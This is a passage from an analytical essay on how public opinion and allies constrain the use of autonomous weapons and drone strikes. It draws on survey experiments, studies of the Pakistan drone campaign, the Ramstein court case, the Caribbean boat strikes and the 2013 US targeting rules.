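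To study concerns about dignity, the researchers contacted the same participants a month later, and 836 responded. They rated statements such as "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans" and judged an imaginary autonomous execution machine in a prison. People with stronger concerns about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone in the main experiment. This link did not appear among those who had read that the human-piloted drone was more likely to hit civilians, and it disappeared after weighting. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a human-piloted drone and by an autonomous one, but 41 percent thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. Ordinary people may not express the objection in terms of dignity, as philosophers do; one participant wrote that if a drone kills people, "it needs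 to be done by human hands".

Rosendorf and his colleagues warn that rules based on public opposition to autonomous weapons may not last if the weapons prove more accurate than people. Their results support this, with two qualifications. Participants could not refuse to strike, since those who answered "neither" had to pick a drone anyway, so preferring the autonomous drone did not necessarily mean approving of it. They were also told of its accuracy as a fact established in earlier operations. In a real war, a defence ministry would make that claim, outsiders would dispute it, and the public would have little means of judging who was right.

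Because nearly all such experiments used American respondents and terrorist targets, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, now joined by Anja Dahlmann, ran a new one in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. *Mind over Metal* (2026) varied the risk of misidentification and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk changed opinion in a similar way in all four countries, and the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. These results remove the most obvious reason to discount the earlier one, which was that the effect of accuracy might be limited to Americans considering terrorist targets.

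Accuracy did not persuade everyone, however. In *Morally Opposed?* (2026), Michael Horowitz and Sarah Maxey distinguish people who object on moral conviction to removing humans from life-and-death decisions from people whose objection depends on how well the weapons work. Better technology can win over the second group but gives the first no reason to change their minds. In the 2022 experiment, about a third of participants still wanted a human pilot when that choice was much more likely to kill civilians. This gives a rough estimate of how many Americans hold such a moral conviction, though some participants may have disbelieved the figures. The share was roughly similar in the December 2020 Ipsos poll, where about 66 percent of those who opposed autonomous weapons, or about 41 percent of all respondents, said that the weapons would "cross a moral line".

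### Six uses of military AI in nine countries

Autonomous weapons are only a small part of what armies do with AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines whether objections to these weapons extend to other military uses of AI. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online between late January and early March 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated six uses of military AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses involve killing and three do not, and within each set the machine's share of the decision increases from one use to the next.

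| Use of AI | UK | Germany | US | China | Average of nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
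| Suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

People in every country rated the fully autonomous weapon lowest. On average, it scored 0.4 points below software that suggests attacks, about the same as the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated of the other five uses. On average, people rated software that picks targets for air strikes almost as favourably as software that plans evacuations.

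Jungherr and colleagues conclude that the public is not opposed to military AI in general, since average ratings are above "the scale midpoint of 3.5", but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. Their remark that only the British average for the autonomous weapon falls below the midpoint is correct only if the midpoint is 4. Their conclusion still holds for the other five uses, whose averages are all well above 4. The correction matters more for the autonomous weapon, because the German average of 4.15 is barely on the favourable side and the British average of 3.89 is so close to 4 that sampling error could account for the gap. The public is divided in both countries, with answers spread widely across the scale.

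The averages also leave out people who felt unable to judge. In France, 28.5 percent of respondents chose "cannot assess" for all six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China. People who gave no ratings tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy in principle and to see fewer benefits in AI, so the true averages are probably a little lower.

Respondents were much firmer about the principle of human control than about a weapon without it. Average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control ranged from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany on a seven-point scale. Yet the same Germans gave 4.15 to a system that destroys enemy units with no human intervention. Some may have pictured a defence against missiles or tanks, or assumed that a commander who switches the system on remains in control. Others may sincerely hold the principle but not apply it to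 a concrete case, which would fit Horowitz's point that many people's views on the subject are still unformed.

To explain who supports military AI, the researchers measured how much people expect society to benefit from AI, for instance through economic growth or better crisis planning, how dangerous they think it is, their willingness to use military force, and their principled opposition to lethal autonomy. The measure of opposition combines the statement about life-and-death decisions with two others on the ethics of autonomous weapons. The coefficients below show how many points the rating changes on the seven-point scale when one attitude is one standard deviation stronger and the others stay the same.

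| Attitude | Average of all six uses | Fully autonomous lethal use only |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| AI is dangerous | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Willingness to use military force | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Across all six uses, principled opposition has almost no relationship with support, and the margin of error includes zero. For the autonomous weapon alone, the relationship is clearly negative and about eight times as large. Expected benefits are the strongest predictor in both cases, but their relationship with support is about thirty times as large as that of principled opposition across the six uses and only about four times as large for the autonomous weapon. The researchers had not planned the single-use analysis before collecting the data. The pattern is still plausible because the relationship between principled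 opposition and support goes from slightly positive for the three non-lethal uses (+0.04) to negative for the three lethal ones (−0.08), and is more negative again for the autonomous weapon alone.

Principled opposition predicts little even though people differ in how strongly they hold it. In most of the countries, answers about the principle vary nearly as much as answers about AI's benefits, so near-universal agreement cannot explain the weak relationship. People who hold the principle more strongly than others are no less willing to accept AI that analyses images or jams radios.

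The wording of the one weapons use in the survey probably makes opposition look weaker than it is. Respondents read about a "defense system" that destroys enemy units on the battlefield, with no mention of civilians or offensive use. Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon to show a stronger link with principled opposition. The defensive version was still the least popular use everywhere.

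Surprisingly, people who think AI is dangerous are more supportive of military AI. The researchers suggest that some respondents want their own country to have a dangerous technology because rivals will have it, or that people who take AI seriously see it as both promising and risky. Another possibility is that some people give high ratings to whatever they read, which would push every coefficient upwards. If so, the true effect of principled opposition would be somewhat more negative than −0.17, and the effect of expected benefits would be smaller than it appears. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations or show that a more favourable view of civilian AI causes support for military AI.

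Differences between countries account for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, distrust of Russia is associated with slightly more support for military AI.

### How firm the opposition is

American opinion of autonomous weapons has changed little, even though AI has changed greatly. The closest comparison over time comes from four polls that differ in sample and wording.

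| Year | Poll of Americans | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Carpenter, through YouGov | 55% | 26% |
| 2015 | Horowitz, no added context | 48% | 38% |
| 2018 | Ipsos, American respondents | 52% | 24% |
| 2025 | Gallup, on "AI-enabled weapons" | 48% | 39% |

About half of Americans were opposed in each survey. Support varied more, but with no clear trend. The two higher figures come from Horowitz's convenience sample, which did not represent the whole population, and from a Gallup question about a category broader than autonomous weapons.

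The same Gallup poll surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that support for autonomous weapons rose from 39 to 53 percent when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. Strong support about doubled, to 25 percent. Horowitz had also found that support increased when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons. In the first section's inequality, a rival's programme raises a weapon's military benefit and lowers its legitimacy cost. Legitimacy is therefore likely to restrain governments least when they most want the weapon. A rival's programme may matter more than who the enemy is, since the four-country experiment found no difference between fighting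 terrorists and fighting an aggressive state.

Public opposition to autonomous weapons is broad and has lasted for more than a decade, but for many people it depends on beliefs about accuracy and on what other countries do. On the rough estimates above, perhaps a third of the public would remain opposed even if the machine made fewer mistakes. People object mainly to weapons that kill without a person's decision. Software that selects targets for people to approve provokes little objection when described in a sentence, so a government that buys it can expect a low legitimacy cost at first.

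None of these studies measured opinion after a real attack in which people learned that a machine had chosen the wrong target. But if a small advantage in accuracy can persuade half the public to support these weapons, as the experiments suggest, a well-publicised mistake could lose that support just as quickly. The drone surveys suggest that civilian deaths would do the most harm.

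## Drone strikes in Pakistan: militant propaganda, local opinion and recruitment

The survey respondents in the last two sections lived far from any strike. American drones operated over Pakistan's Federally Administered Tribal Areas, on the Afghan border, for more than a decade. Militants there could use the strikes as propaganda, and angry relatives of the victims could join the militants. If strikes carry a legitimacy cost among the population under attack, it should be easier to find there than almost anywhere else.

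The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran the drone campaign in Pakistan. Its first strike, in June 2004, killed the Taliban leader Nek Muhammad. *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, by the economists Saeed and Spagat, uses a count that the think tank New America compiles from news reports. By that count, the CIA launched 9 strikes from 2005 to 2007, 36 in 2008 and 122 in 2010, the peak year. Strikes fell to 10 in 2015 and to single digits by 2018. Of the 414 strikes in the count, 48 took place under George W. Bush, 353 under Obama and 13 under Trump. Two other organisations count 404 and 430 strikes.

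*Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (Mahmood and Jetter 2019) finds that 418 of the 420 American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2006 to 2016 hit the tribal areas, and that 93 percent hit two districts, North and South Waziristan. Pakistan allowed no American ground troops or other American air strikes there, so researchers can more easily separate the effects of drones from those of other American operations.

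New America estimates that the strikes killed between 2,366 and 3,702 people, including 245 to 303 civilians and a similar number whom it could not classify. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's estimate for civilians is higher, at 424 to 969 (Butt 2019, *Article Review 108*). Both estimates are rough, because militants often cordoned off strike sites and the Pakistani army controlled access to the region. Strikes became more frequent under Obama, but by New America's figures the average number of civilians killed per strike fell from between two and three under Bush to about 0.4.

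### Strikes as propaganda

Militant groups used the strikes heavily in their messaging. Mahmood and Jetter describe al-Qaeda videos that used footage of strikes to portray the United States as an oppressor of Muslims. Pakistani Taliban magazines presented drones as weapons against Islam and blamed Pakistan's government and army for letting them in. One magazine printed the story of a six-year-old fighter who vows to avenge family and friends killed by drones.

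In *The Crusade and the Swap of Stances*, Ibrahim al-Rubaish (2014) went further, claiming that drones drive Muslims to jihad and that Obama "is actually building an army which he will fight against eventually". Al-Rubaish was a senior cleric in al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and wrote the article for its English-language magazine, *Inspire*. The article documents the group's message, but it is poor evidence that the message worked, because recruiters have an interest in telling readers that others are joining.

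In a 2014 article, Marina Powers compared how often 26 accusations against the United States appeared in al-Qaeda propaganda from before the drone strikes and from the drone era. The earlier propaganda relied more on vaguer charges that America meddled in other countries, tolerated immorality and was an occupier. In the drone era, al-Qaeda more often accused it of cowardly, illegal acts and of killing civilians indiscriminately. The comparison cannot show that drones caused the whole shift, since the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were also killing civilians. But the charge of cowardice fits a weapon whose operator faces no risk, and civilian deaths also reduced support for strikes the most in the American and European survey experiments.

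Smith and Walsh (2013), in *Do Drone Strikes Degrade Al Qaeda?*, found little evidence that strikes reduced al-Qaeda's propaganda output. They reasoned that a weakened al-Qaeda would produce less propaganda, which was one of its priorities and which outsiders can count, unlike most of what a secret organisation does. Watts, Johnston and colleagues (2017), in *Limited Intervention*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, found only a very small drop in statements from militants in Pakistan, lasting one month after a strike. In months when militants lost a senior figure, they issued about three more statements than usual. Civilian deaths had no clear effect on the total, so militants seem to have changed what they said about America more than the number of statements they issued.

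Islamic State later used its own drones for propaganda. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, it released videos of small drones dropping explosives on Iraqi troops. These videos emphasized the group's skill more than its enemy's cruelty.

### What people in Waziristan said

Propaganda about drone strikes harms the attacker if it brings in recruits. In *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (2018), the political scientist Aqil Shah concluded that neither the strikes nor anger about them had contributed significantly to militant recruitment. He interviewed 167 adults from North Waziristan, the most heavily targeted district. Most knew, or knew of, someone in their clan or village with links to militants, but none believed that the person had joined because a relative had died in a drone strike. According to Saeed and Spagat, 71 percent of Shah's respondents said that strikes did not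 create new militants, 8 percent said that they did, and the rest were unsure. Shah attributes recruitment to other causes, including Taliban coercion and the Pakistani army's habit of punishing whole clans for sheltering militants.

Shah also looked for effects beyond the tribal areas. Of 16 counterterrorism officers he interviewed, 14 thought that militancy had led to the drone strikes rather than the other way round. He then used a 2017 police survey of 500 detained terrorists in the southern province of Sindh. According to *Drone Blowback*, his summary for the website Lawfare, 41 percent said unemployment or money troubles had finally drawn them to a banned group, 40 percent cited religious concerns and 16 percent cited psychological problems.

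The survey is weaker evidence than these figures make it seem. When the police asked what had first made violence in the name of Islam seem justified, the most common answer, at 41.4 percent, was Western opposition to Islam. None of the answers Shah reports mentions drones, so a prisoner who was angry about them might well have chosen Western opposition to Islam. The prisoners were also answering the police who held them, and the survey took place in a province far from the strikes.

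Shah's interviews drew more criticism. In 2016 he published early results from 147 of them in the *Washington Post*, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn republished the article. He reported that 79 percent of respondents endorsed drones. Madiha Tahir and Mahvish Ahmad, two doctoral researchers who had also collected interviews in the region, objected that his sample did not represent the population and that by giving percentages he implied it did. They also argued that majority opinion reveals little about blowback, because militants had always been a tiny minority and could replace their losses with a few hundred recruits from the 21 percent who had not endorsed drones.

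Shah replied that he had described the sample as unrepresentative in his article. He had used snowball sampling, in which each interviewee introduces others, because people in a war zone are reluctant to discuss drones with strangers. He had included elders, party politicians, journalists and aid workers to get a range of views. More than a dozen interviewees were relatives of drone victims, and they told him they wanted redress rather than revenge. He distrusted the opinion polls that contradicted him, since people who fear the Taliban or the army may give a pollster whatever answer seems safe.

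Ahsan Butt, a political scientist at George Mason University, points out that the same fear could have affected Shah's interviews. Shah had also faulted one poll because the fighting had displaced much of the population, though his own respondents were displaced too. Saeed and Spagat add that his sample leaned towards elders, officials, lawyers and reporters. The Taliban targeted such people, which gave them more reason than most to welcome strikes on the group.

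Butt set out the results of four polls in the tribal areas.

| Poll | In favour of strikes | Against |
|---|---|---|
| New America, 2010 | 22% | 76% |
| CAMP, a Pakistani NGO, 2010 | 29% | 59% |
| CAMP, 2011 | 6% | 63% |
| Yousaf, 2017 | 27% | 69% |

Opponents outnumbered supporters by at least two to one in every poll. Shah had argued that such totals hide greater support in North Waziristan, and the 2011 poll partly supports him. He reports that 21 percent of people there thought strikes were always or sometimes justified, more than in any other district, although Tahir and Ahmad put the figure at 16.3 percent. They also report that 58 percent in North Waziristan and 71 percent in South Waziristan thought strikes were never justified. Shah's 79 percent is therefore far from the poll results, even in the district he studied. The polls do not measure whether opposition to strikes led people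 to join the militants.

Butt mainly objects to Shah's definition of blowback, which counts only a net increase in terrorists. Strikes had other consequences for local people. Taliban gunmen hunting for CIA informants tortured tribal headmen into confessing to espionage, and killed hundreds of headmen and their relatives while seizing control of local rackets. Butt also warns that recruits may surface years later. He cites Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square and in court named drone strikes among his reasons. Shah thinks Shahzad would probably have turned to terrorism anyway. The case shows that drone strikes can be among a terrorist's motives, but not how many other people they have motivated.

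### Wind as a test of cause and effect

Mahmood and Jetter checked whether attacks in Pakistan rose after drone strikes, rather than relying on people's opinions. A simple comparison found no relationship, but it could easily be misleading. The CIA may strike because it expects an attack, which would make strikes appear to increase attacks. Or militants may be easier to find while they are reorganising and too busy to attack, which would make strikes appear to reduce them.

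To get round this, the two economists used an instrumental variable, something that changes the number of strikes and can affect later attacks only through them. They chose wind because drones are light and hard to fly in strong gusts, and the weather does not depend on what militants are planning. If attacks are rarer after windy days, the likely reason is that fewer strikes took place on those days.

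The calculation first uses gust strength at Miran Shah, in North Waziristan, to predict the number of strikes on each of 4,018 days from 2006 to 2016. When gusts were 10 kilometres per hour stronger, there were 0.021 fewer strikes a day, a fifth of the daily average of 0.10. It then compares these predicted strikes with the number of terrorist attacks across Pakistan over the following seven days. The estimates imply that gusts 10 kilometres per hour stronger also meant about 0.092 fewer attacks a day. Dividing 0.092 by 0.021 gives 4.38 extra attacks a day for each strike.

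They published a revised version four years later, Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the wind*.

| | Working paper, 2019 | *Economic Journal*, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attacks a day in the week after a strike | 4.38 | 2.93 |
| Strength of the link between wind and strikes (F-statistic) | 12.3 | 19.4 |
| Share of all attacks due to strikes | 16% | up to 19% |
| Deaths due to strikes | 2,964 | more than 3,000 |

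The F-statistic measures how well wind predicts strikes, and statisticians usually want it to be at least 10. Both versions meet that threshold. Gusts did not predict attacks or Pakistani army operations on the same day. Such a link would have suggested that wind affected the violence other than through drone strikes.

The method is still fragile, because it divides one small number by another. An average day had 2.85 attacks, so a difference of 0.092 is about 3 percent. Any other link between wind and the number of attacks, even a slight one, would be multiplied nearly fiftyfold in the estimate.

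In *Comment on “Gone with the Wind”*, Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023) reproduced every published result and then ran four checks. The main finding passed three. The fourth compared each day only with other days in the same year. The F-statistic fell from 19.4 to 1.1, and the estimated effect became a decrease of 3.7 attacks a day, with a margin of error far larger than the estimate. Less windy years had more strikes, but within a given year windier days did not reliably have fewer. The original result therefore depends largely on differences between 11 years, and years differ in many ways besides their weather.

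The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. An extra 4.38 attacks a day for a week is about 31 attacks per strike. At that rate, 420 strikes would have caused nearly 12,900 attacks, more than the 11,461 that Pakistan suffered over the whole period. Mahmood and Jetter attribute only 16 percent of attacks to drone strikes because they count one day of each strike's effect, although their own estimate has every strike raising attacks for a week. With the published figure of 2.93, the full week's effect comes to about 8,600 attacks, or three quarters of the total. The strikes that wind could prevent may have been unusually provocative, but in that case the estimate doesn't show the effect of the other strikes.

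Saeed and Spagat focused on suicide bombings and used different instruments, combining cloud cover and rain, which block a drone's cameras and missile guidance, with the closure of Shamsi, a Pakistani air base that the CIA's drones had used. They estimate that each strike caused at least one suicide bombing within a month, and that strikes account for 27 to 33 percent of all suicide bombings from July 2008 to the end of 2016. Their instruments predict strikes much better than wind does, but most of that advantage seems to come from the base closure, and much else in Pakistan changed between the periods before and after November 2011, when the base closed. Their result conflicts with Mahmood and Jetter's working paper, which found no significant rise in suicide attacks even two months after a strike.

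Other researchers found that strikes reduced violence. *The Impact of U.S. Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) covered 2007 to 2011 and found some support for the view that strikes helped counterterrorism, though not in the long term. Watts and colleagues found about one fewer militant attack for every five strikes. They also found slightly fewer attacks after months in which strikes killed civilians, contrary to the blowback theory. These studies looked for reactions near the strikes, but Saeed and Spagat found most of the suicide bombings between 100 and 300 kilometres away, where a local study would miss them.

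Yemen may have been different. Watts and colleagues found about 1.5 more attacks there over the six months after a month with civilian deaths, and they suggest that a less coordinated campaign and a weaker local partner explain the difference. The 63 Yemenis interviewed for *Droned Out?* had very negative views of drone strikes and believed that American counterterrorism created new insurgents. Like the evidence Shah collected, these are opinions about recruitment, but they support the opposite conclusion.

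### What the strikes did to al-Qaeda

A drone campaign can help its enemy recruit and still weaken it. The best evidence on al-Qaeda's condition comes from files that American forces captured when they killed its leader, Osama bin Laden, at his compound in May 2011. Loidolt (2022), in *Were Drone Strikes Effective?*, studied more than 400 Arabic documents from the compound, about 250 of them letters to, from or between senior figures.

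Until 2009 al-Qaeda's leaders wrote confidently about their refuge in the tribal areas. The branch that planned attacks in the West suffered first. Its chief described himself as "not competent", and his superiors could not replace him because drones had killed the likeliest successors. In 2010 the losses spread to smugglers, military commanders and the middle ranks. Al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, halted meetings that April, and by early 2011 a letter could take two or three months to arrive. In January 2011 bin Laden told his followers to leave the region altogether. Some refused, saying they preferred death to arrest.

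Loidolt found no letter in which the leaders reported that strikes had increased local support. Bin Laden instead warned his affiliates not to ask too much of the tribes, because his Waziri hosts had told him that the bombing had exhausted them. The letters contrast sharply with al-Rubaish's boast in *Inspire*, and their writers had less reason to exaggerate because they were writing in secret to their own commanders. But the letters stop in May 2011, three years before that boast, and Loidolt takes a subject's absence from them as a sign that nothing had changed. Leaders in hiding may not have known who was joining the lower ranks. The letters also contain little about recruitment by the Pakistani Taliban, which an angry villager could have joined just as easily.

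Damaging a militant organisation does not always reduce its attacks. Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, compared strikes that killed the militant leader they targeted with strikes that missed. Whether a missile hits is largely a matter of luck, so the groups whose leaders survived are a reasonable comparison. Groups whose leaders were killed carried out 47.7 to 70.3 percent more attacks than those groups in three of the six months after the strike, with no clear difference in the other three.

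Rigterink's explanation is that new leaders struggle to control their men, who often want more violence than their commanders do. Consistent with this, attacks on civilians, infighting and unclaimed attacks all increased. Mahmood and Jetter had interpreted a rise in unclaimed attacks as a hint that ordinary Pakistanis were taking up arms, though they allowed for the other possibility. If Rigterink is right, attacks can increase after a strike without any new recruits. However, her comparison cannot rule out blowback, because a strike that misses its target may anger people as much as one that hits, and the effect of that anger would cancel out when the two are compared.

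### Effects on the pace of strikes

Militants clearly used the strikes as propaganda, but whether this won them recruits is disputed. Shah's interviews make it unlikely that strikes were the main reason people became militants, and the weather studies are too fragile to show how many joined because of strikes. No researcher has counted recruits directly, and Johnston and Sarbahi say their data cannot show whether recruitment rose.

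Neither slowed the campaign while it was growing. The CIA went from 9 strikes in three years to 122 in one as the accusations against it became more specific. Some senior Americans worried about blowback. Tahir and Ahmad quote James Cartwright, a retired general who had been the second-highest-ranking American officer, warning that even precise strikes would "upset people". But Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, believed that terrorists would have killed many more people without the strikes. A government that shares Hayden's view sees no drawback to the strikes, so it has no reason to hold back.

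The share of Pakistanis with an unfavourable view of the United States roughly tracked the number of drone strikes. The table compares New America's strike counts with Pew Research Center polling, using figures from Saeed and Spagat and from Butt.

| Year | Strikes | Unfavourable view, same year | Unfavourable view, next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 36 | 63% | 68% |
| 2010 | 122 | 68% | 73% |
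| 2013 | 26 | 72% | 59% |

Butt concludes that drones were a key cause of anti-Americanism, but acknowledges that a correlation cannot prove this. Other events clearly mattered too, since unfavourable views peaked at 80 percent in 2012, after the raid on bin Laden's compound and after NATO forces mistakenly killed 24 Pakistani soldiers in November 2011. The figures suggest that strikes affected opinion, but they are not evidence of an effect in the other direction.

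The decline after 2010 has several better explanations. Al-Qaeda was leaving Waziristan, so there were fewer of its leaders to hit. Pakistan's closure of the Shamsi base in November 2011 is a clear example of a host state imposing a cost, but Pakistan was responding to the deaths of its soldiers, not to drone strikes. Its official objections and the stricter American rules of 2013 may also have contributed. American voters probably encouraged strikes. *Strategic Drones* (Alfano, Clarr and colleagues) finds that American drone strikes in Pakistan and three other countries were significantly more likely before US elections, while air strikes by piloted aircraft, which are unpopular, showed no such change.

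Blowback may have had so little influence because it mainly harmed Pakistanis, who had no say in whether the CIA launched another strike. Most of the attacks in Mahmood and Jetter's data were on Pakistani government targets, and the roughly 3,000 deaths that they attribute to strikes all occurred in Pakistan. In the inequality from the first section, L includes only what the deciding government expects to lose, so it would leave out most of this harm even if the highest estimates of blowback were correct.

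## American drone strikes: objections from partner states and the rules since 2013

A partner government could restrain Washington even when American voters approve of drone strikes. Pakistan's government, for example, could close a runway, while villagers in Waziristan had no way to make the CIA stop. Serious objections have come from Pakistan in 2011 and 2012, from Yemeni relatives of people killed in strikes, who pursued a case in the German courts between 2014 and 2025, and from European and Latin American governments since September 2025.

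### Pakistan closes a base

In mid-2011, after the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, Pakistani ministers said the Americans had to leave Shamsi, the CIA's remote airstrip in Balochistan, but the Americans stayed. On 26 November, NATO aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at Salala, a post on the Afghan border. Pakistan immediately closed NATO's supply routes into Afghanistan and gave the Americans 15 days to leave Shamsi, which they did.

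The aircraft at Salala were crewed, so the closure was not a penalty for drone strikes, though anger about drones may have made Pakistan more willing to act.

The United States also lost little from the closure of Shamsi. American officials told the *Washington Post* in July 2011 that the CIA had stopped launching armed drones from the base about three months earlier and was using bases in Afghanistan instead. If they were right, the closure cannot explain much of the later fall in strikes, which weakens Saeed and Spagat's use of the closure to predict strikes. The CIA did pause its strikes from mid-November 2011 until 10 January 2012, while relations with Pakistan were at their worst.

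On 12 April 2012 Pakistan's parliament unanimously adopted its terms for repairing relations with the United States, which included an immediate end to drone strikes and an apology for the deaths of Pakistani soldiers at Salala. A drone struck North Waziristan on 29 April. In July the United States said it was sorry for the soldiers' deaths, and Pakistan reopened the supply routes although the strikes were continuing. Leon Panetta, the American defense secretary, had put the cost of the closed routes at $100 million a month, so Pakistan had leverage but settled for the apology.

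Pakistan's leaders may never have wanted the strikes to stop. A 2008 American diplomatic cable, which WikiLeaks later published, quotes Prime Minister Yousuf Raza Gilani as saying of the strikes, "We'll protest in the National Assembly and then ignore it." Gilani was still prime minister when parliament voted against the strikes in 2012. When a host state privately consents to strikes, its public objections impose a much smaller cost than they appear to.

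Pakistan had more success later. In August 2013 the American secretary of state, John Kerry, said in Islamabad that he hoped the strikes would end "very, very soon". Jadaliyya, an online magazine about the Middle East, described a plan to wind them down as essentially a precondition for resuming talks that had broken down after Salala. The strikes continued, and in November one killed the Pakistani Taliban's leader as the government was preparing to negotiate with the group. But in late December 2013 the CIA paused its strikes for nearly six months, reportedly because Pakistan had asked for restraint during those negotiations. It resumed them in June 2014, days after militants attacked Karachi airport. This is the clearest case of a partner's request stopping the strikes, but the pause lasted only as long as Pakistan wanted to talk to the militants.

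### The relay station at Ramstein

In Germany, the objection came from private individuals. On 29 August 2012, an American drone strike on the Yemeni village of Khashamir killed a cleric who had preached against al-Qaeda and a young policeman from the same family. Their relatives learned that the strike had probably depended on Ramstein, an American air base in Germany. Pilots in the United States send their commands by cable to Ramstein, where a station relays them by satellite to drones over Yemen, because the Earth's curvature blocks a direct signal. In 2014, the relatives asked a court to order the German government to stop the United States from using the base for strikes in Yemen.

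A court in Cologne dismissed the case in 2015. In March 2019 an appeal court in Münster partly agreed with the relatives. It ordered the government to find out whether strikes that relied on Ramstein complied with international law and, if necessary, to press the Americans to comply. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that ruling in November 2020, and the relatives took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, Germany's highest court.

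Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaint on 15 July 2025. The judges accepted that Germany has a general duty to protect basic human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even for foreigners abroad. A person can enforce that duty only if the case has a sufficient link to German state authority and there is a serious danger that the other state is systematically breaking international law. The court did not find such a danger, so it did not decide whether a relay station is a sufficient link.

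The United States lost nothing in eleven years of litigation. Losing Ramstein might have disrupted the strikes without ending them, because the air force had planned a second relay station at Sigonella, in Sicily. The principle could still matter, since a looser American policy would make systematic violations easier to prove. But a new plaintiff would have to show a pattern of unlawful strikes and overcome the wide discretion the court gives the German government in foreign affairs.

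Italy did limit American drone strikes from its territory. In 2016 it agreed to let armed American drones fly from Sigonella over Libya, but only to protect personnel on the ground, and it kept the right to approve each mission. The United States had also wanted permission for offensive strikes. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Italian officials feared opposition at home. Italy's ban on offensive strikes applied only to Sigonella, and the United States could still launch them from elsewhere.

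### Boats in the Caribbean

On 2 September 2025 the United States began killing people in boats that it accused of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and then in the eastern Pacific. The administration says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Its critics say the dead were civilians whom the coast guard could have arrested. Turse (2026), in *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes*, describes the first twelve months as a year of murders. According to the Associated Press, the administration has offered little evidence that the dead were "narco-terrorists".

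Allies responded by limiting the intelligence they shared, which was the easiest thing for them to withhold. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing information about suspected smuggling boats more than a month earlier, because it thought the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said that nothing had impeded the operation. Some British cooperation continued. *UK military personnel served on US warships in Caribbean during strikes* (Overton, 2026) uses defence ministry records to show that British personnel were aboard American ships in the region during the campaign.

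Colombia objected more loudly. Associated Press' *Colombia to suspend intelligence sharing with US over boat strikes* (2025) reports that President Gustavo Petro ordered his security forces to stop sharing intelligence with the United States until the strikes ended. Within days his interior minister said that cooperation with American agencies would continue. The United States had carried out about 20 boat strikes by then. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports 73 strikes and at least 246 deaths by 30 November 2026.

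Elections then changed Colombia's position. Abelardo de la Espriella, whom President Donald Trump had backed, took office in August 2026. According to ABC News' *After killing hundreds in boat strikes, US military expands campaign on land* (2026), the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said de la Espriella had asked for more American military involvement. Hegseth announced that Colombia, Honduras and Guatemala would allow joint operations on their soil, and promised the "same effect on land" as at sea. Guatemala denied agreeing to this. Ecuador had begun similar missions with the United States in March.

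The pace of the boat strikes fell in late 2026. CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026) counted 69 strikes by 20 September, so the military disclosed only four more in the next ten weeks, down from more than one a week. Britain's and Colombia's objections may not explain the drop, which came almost a year later, when Colombia had become more willing to help. Smugglers may have changed their routes, or the military may have moved its effort to land.

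The boat strikes are also an imperfect test of legitimacy costs for drones, because the military has used crewed aircraft as well. London and Bogotá objected to killing suspects without trial, an objection that would apply whatever fired the missile. The objection also extended beyond this campaign. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) argues that allies are reassessing their intelligence needs and moving towards greater autonomy. If they become less willing to share intelligence in general, the United States may lose information elsewhere because of the boat strikes, and nobody will be able to trace the loss to them.

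### How the near-certainty rule worked

While partner states objected, the United States was writing its own rules for drone strikes. Before a strike, analysts build a case against the target and an intelligence officer presents it to a commander. Software then estimates how many bystanders the blast would hit, and a lawyer compares the estimate with the number the rules allow. Under George W. Bush, the standard was "reasonable certainty", which tolerated some civilian deaths. The CIA also carried out signature strikes, in which it attacked unidentified people because they behaved like militants.

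The Presidential Policy Guidance of 22 May 2013 raised the standard for strikes outside areas of active hostilities, mainly in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also needed near certainty that they had the right target and that no civilians would die. President Obama announced the policy in a speech the next day.

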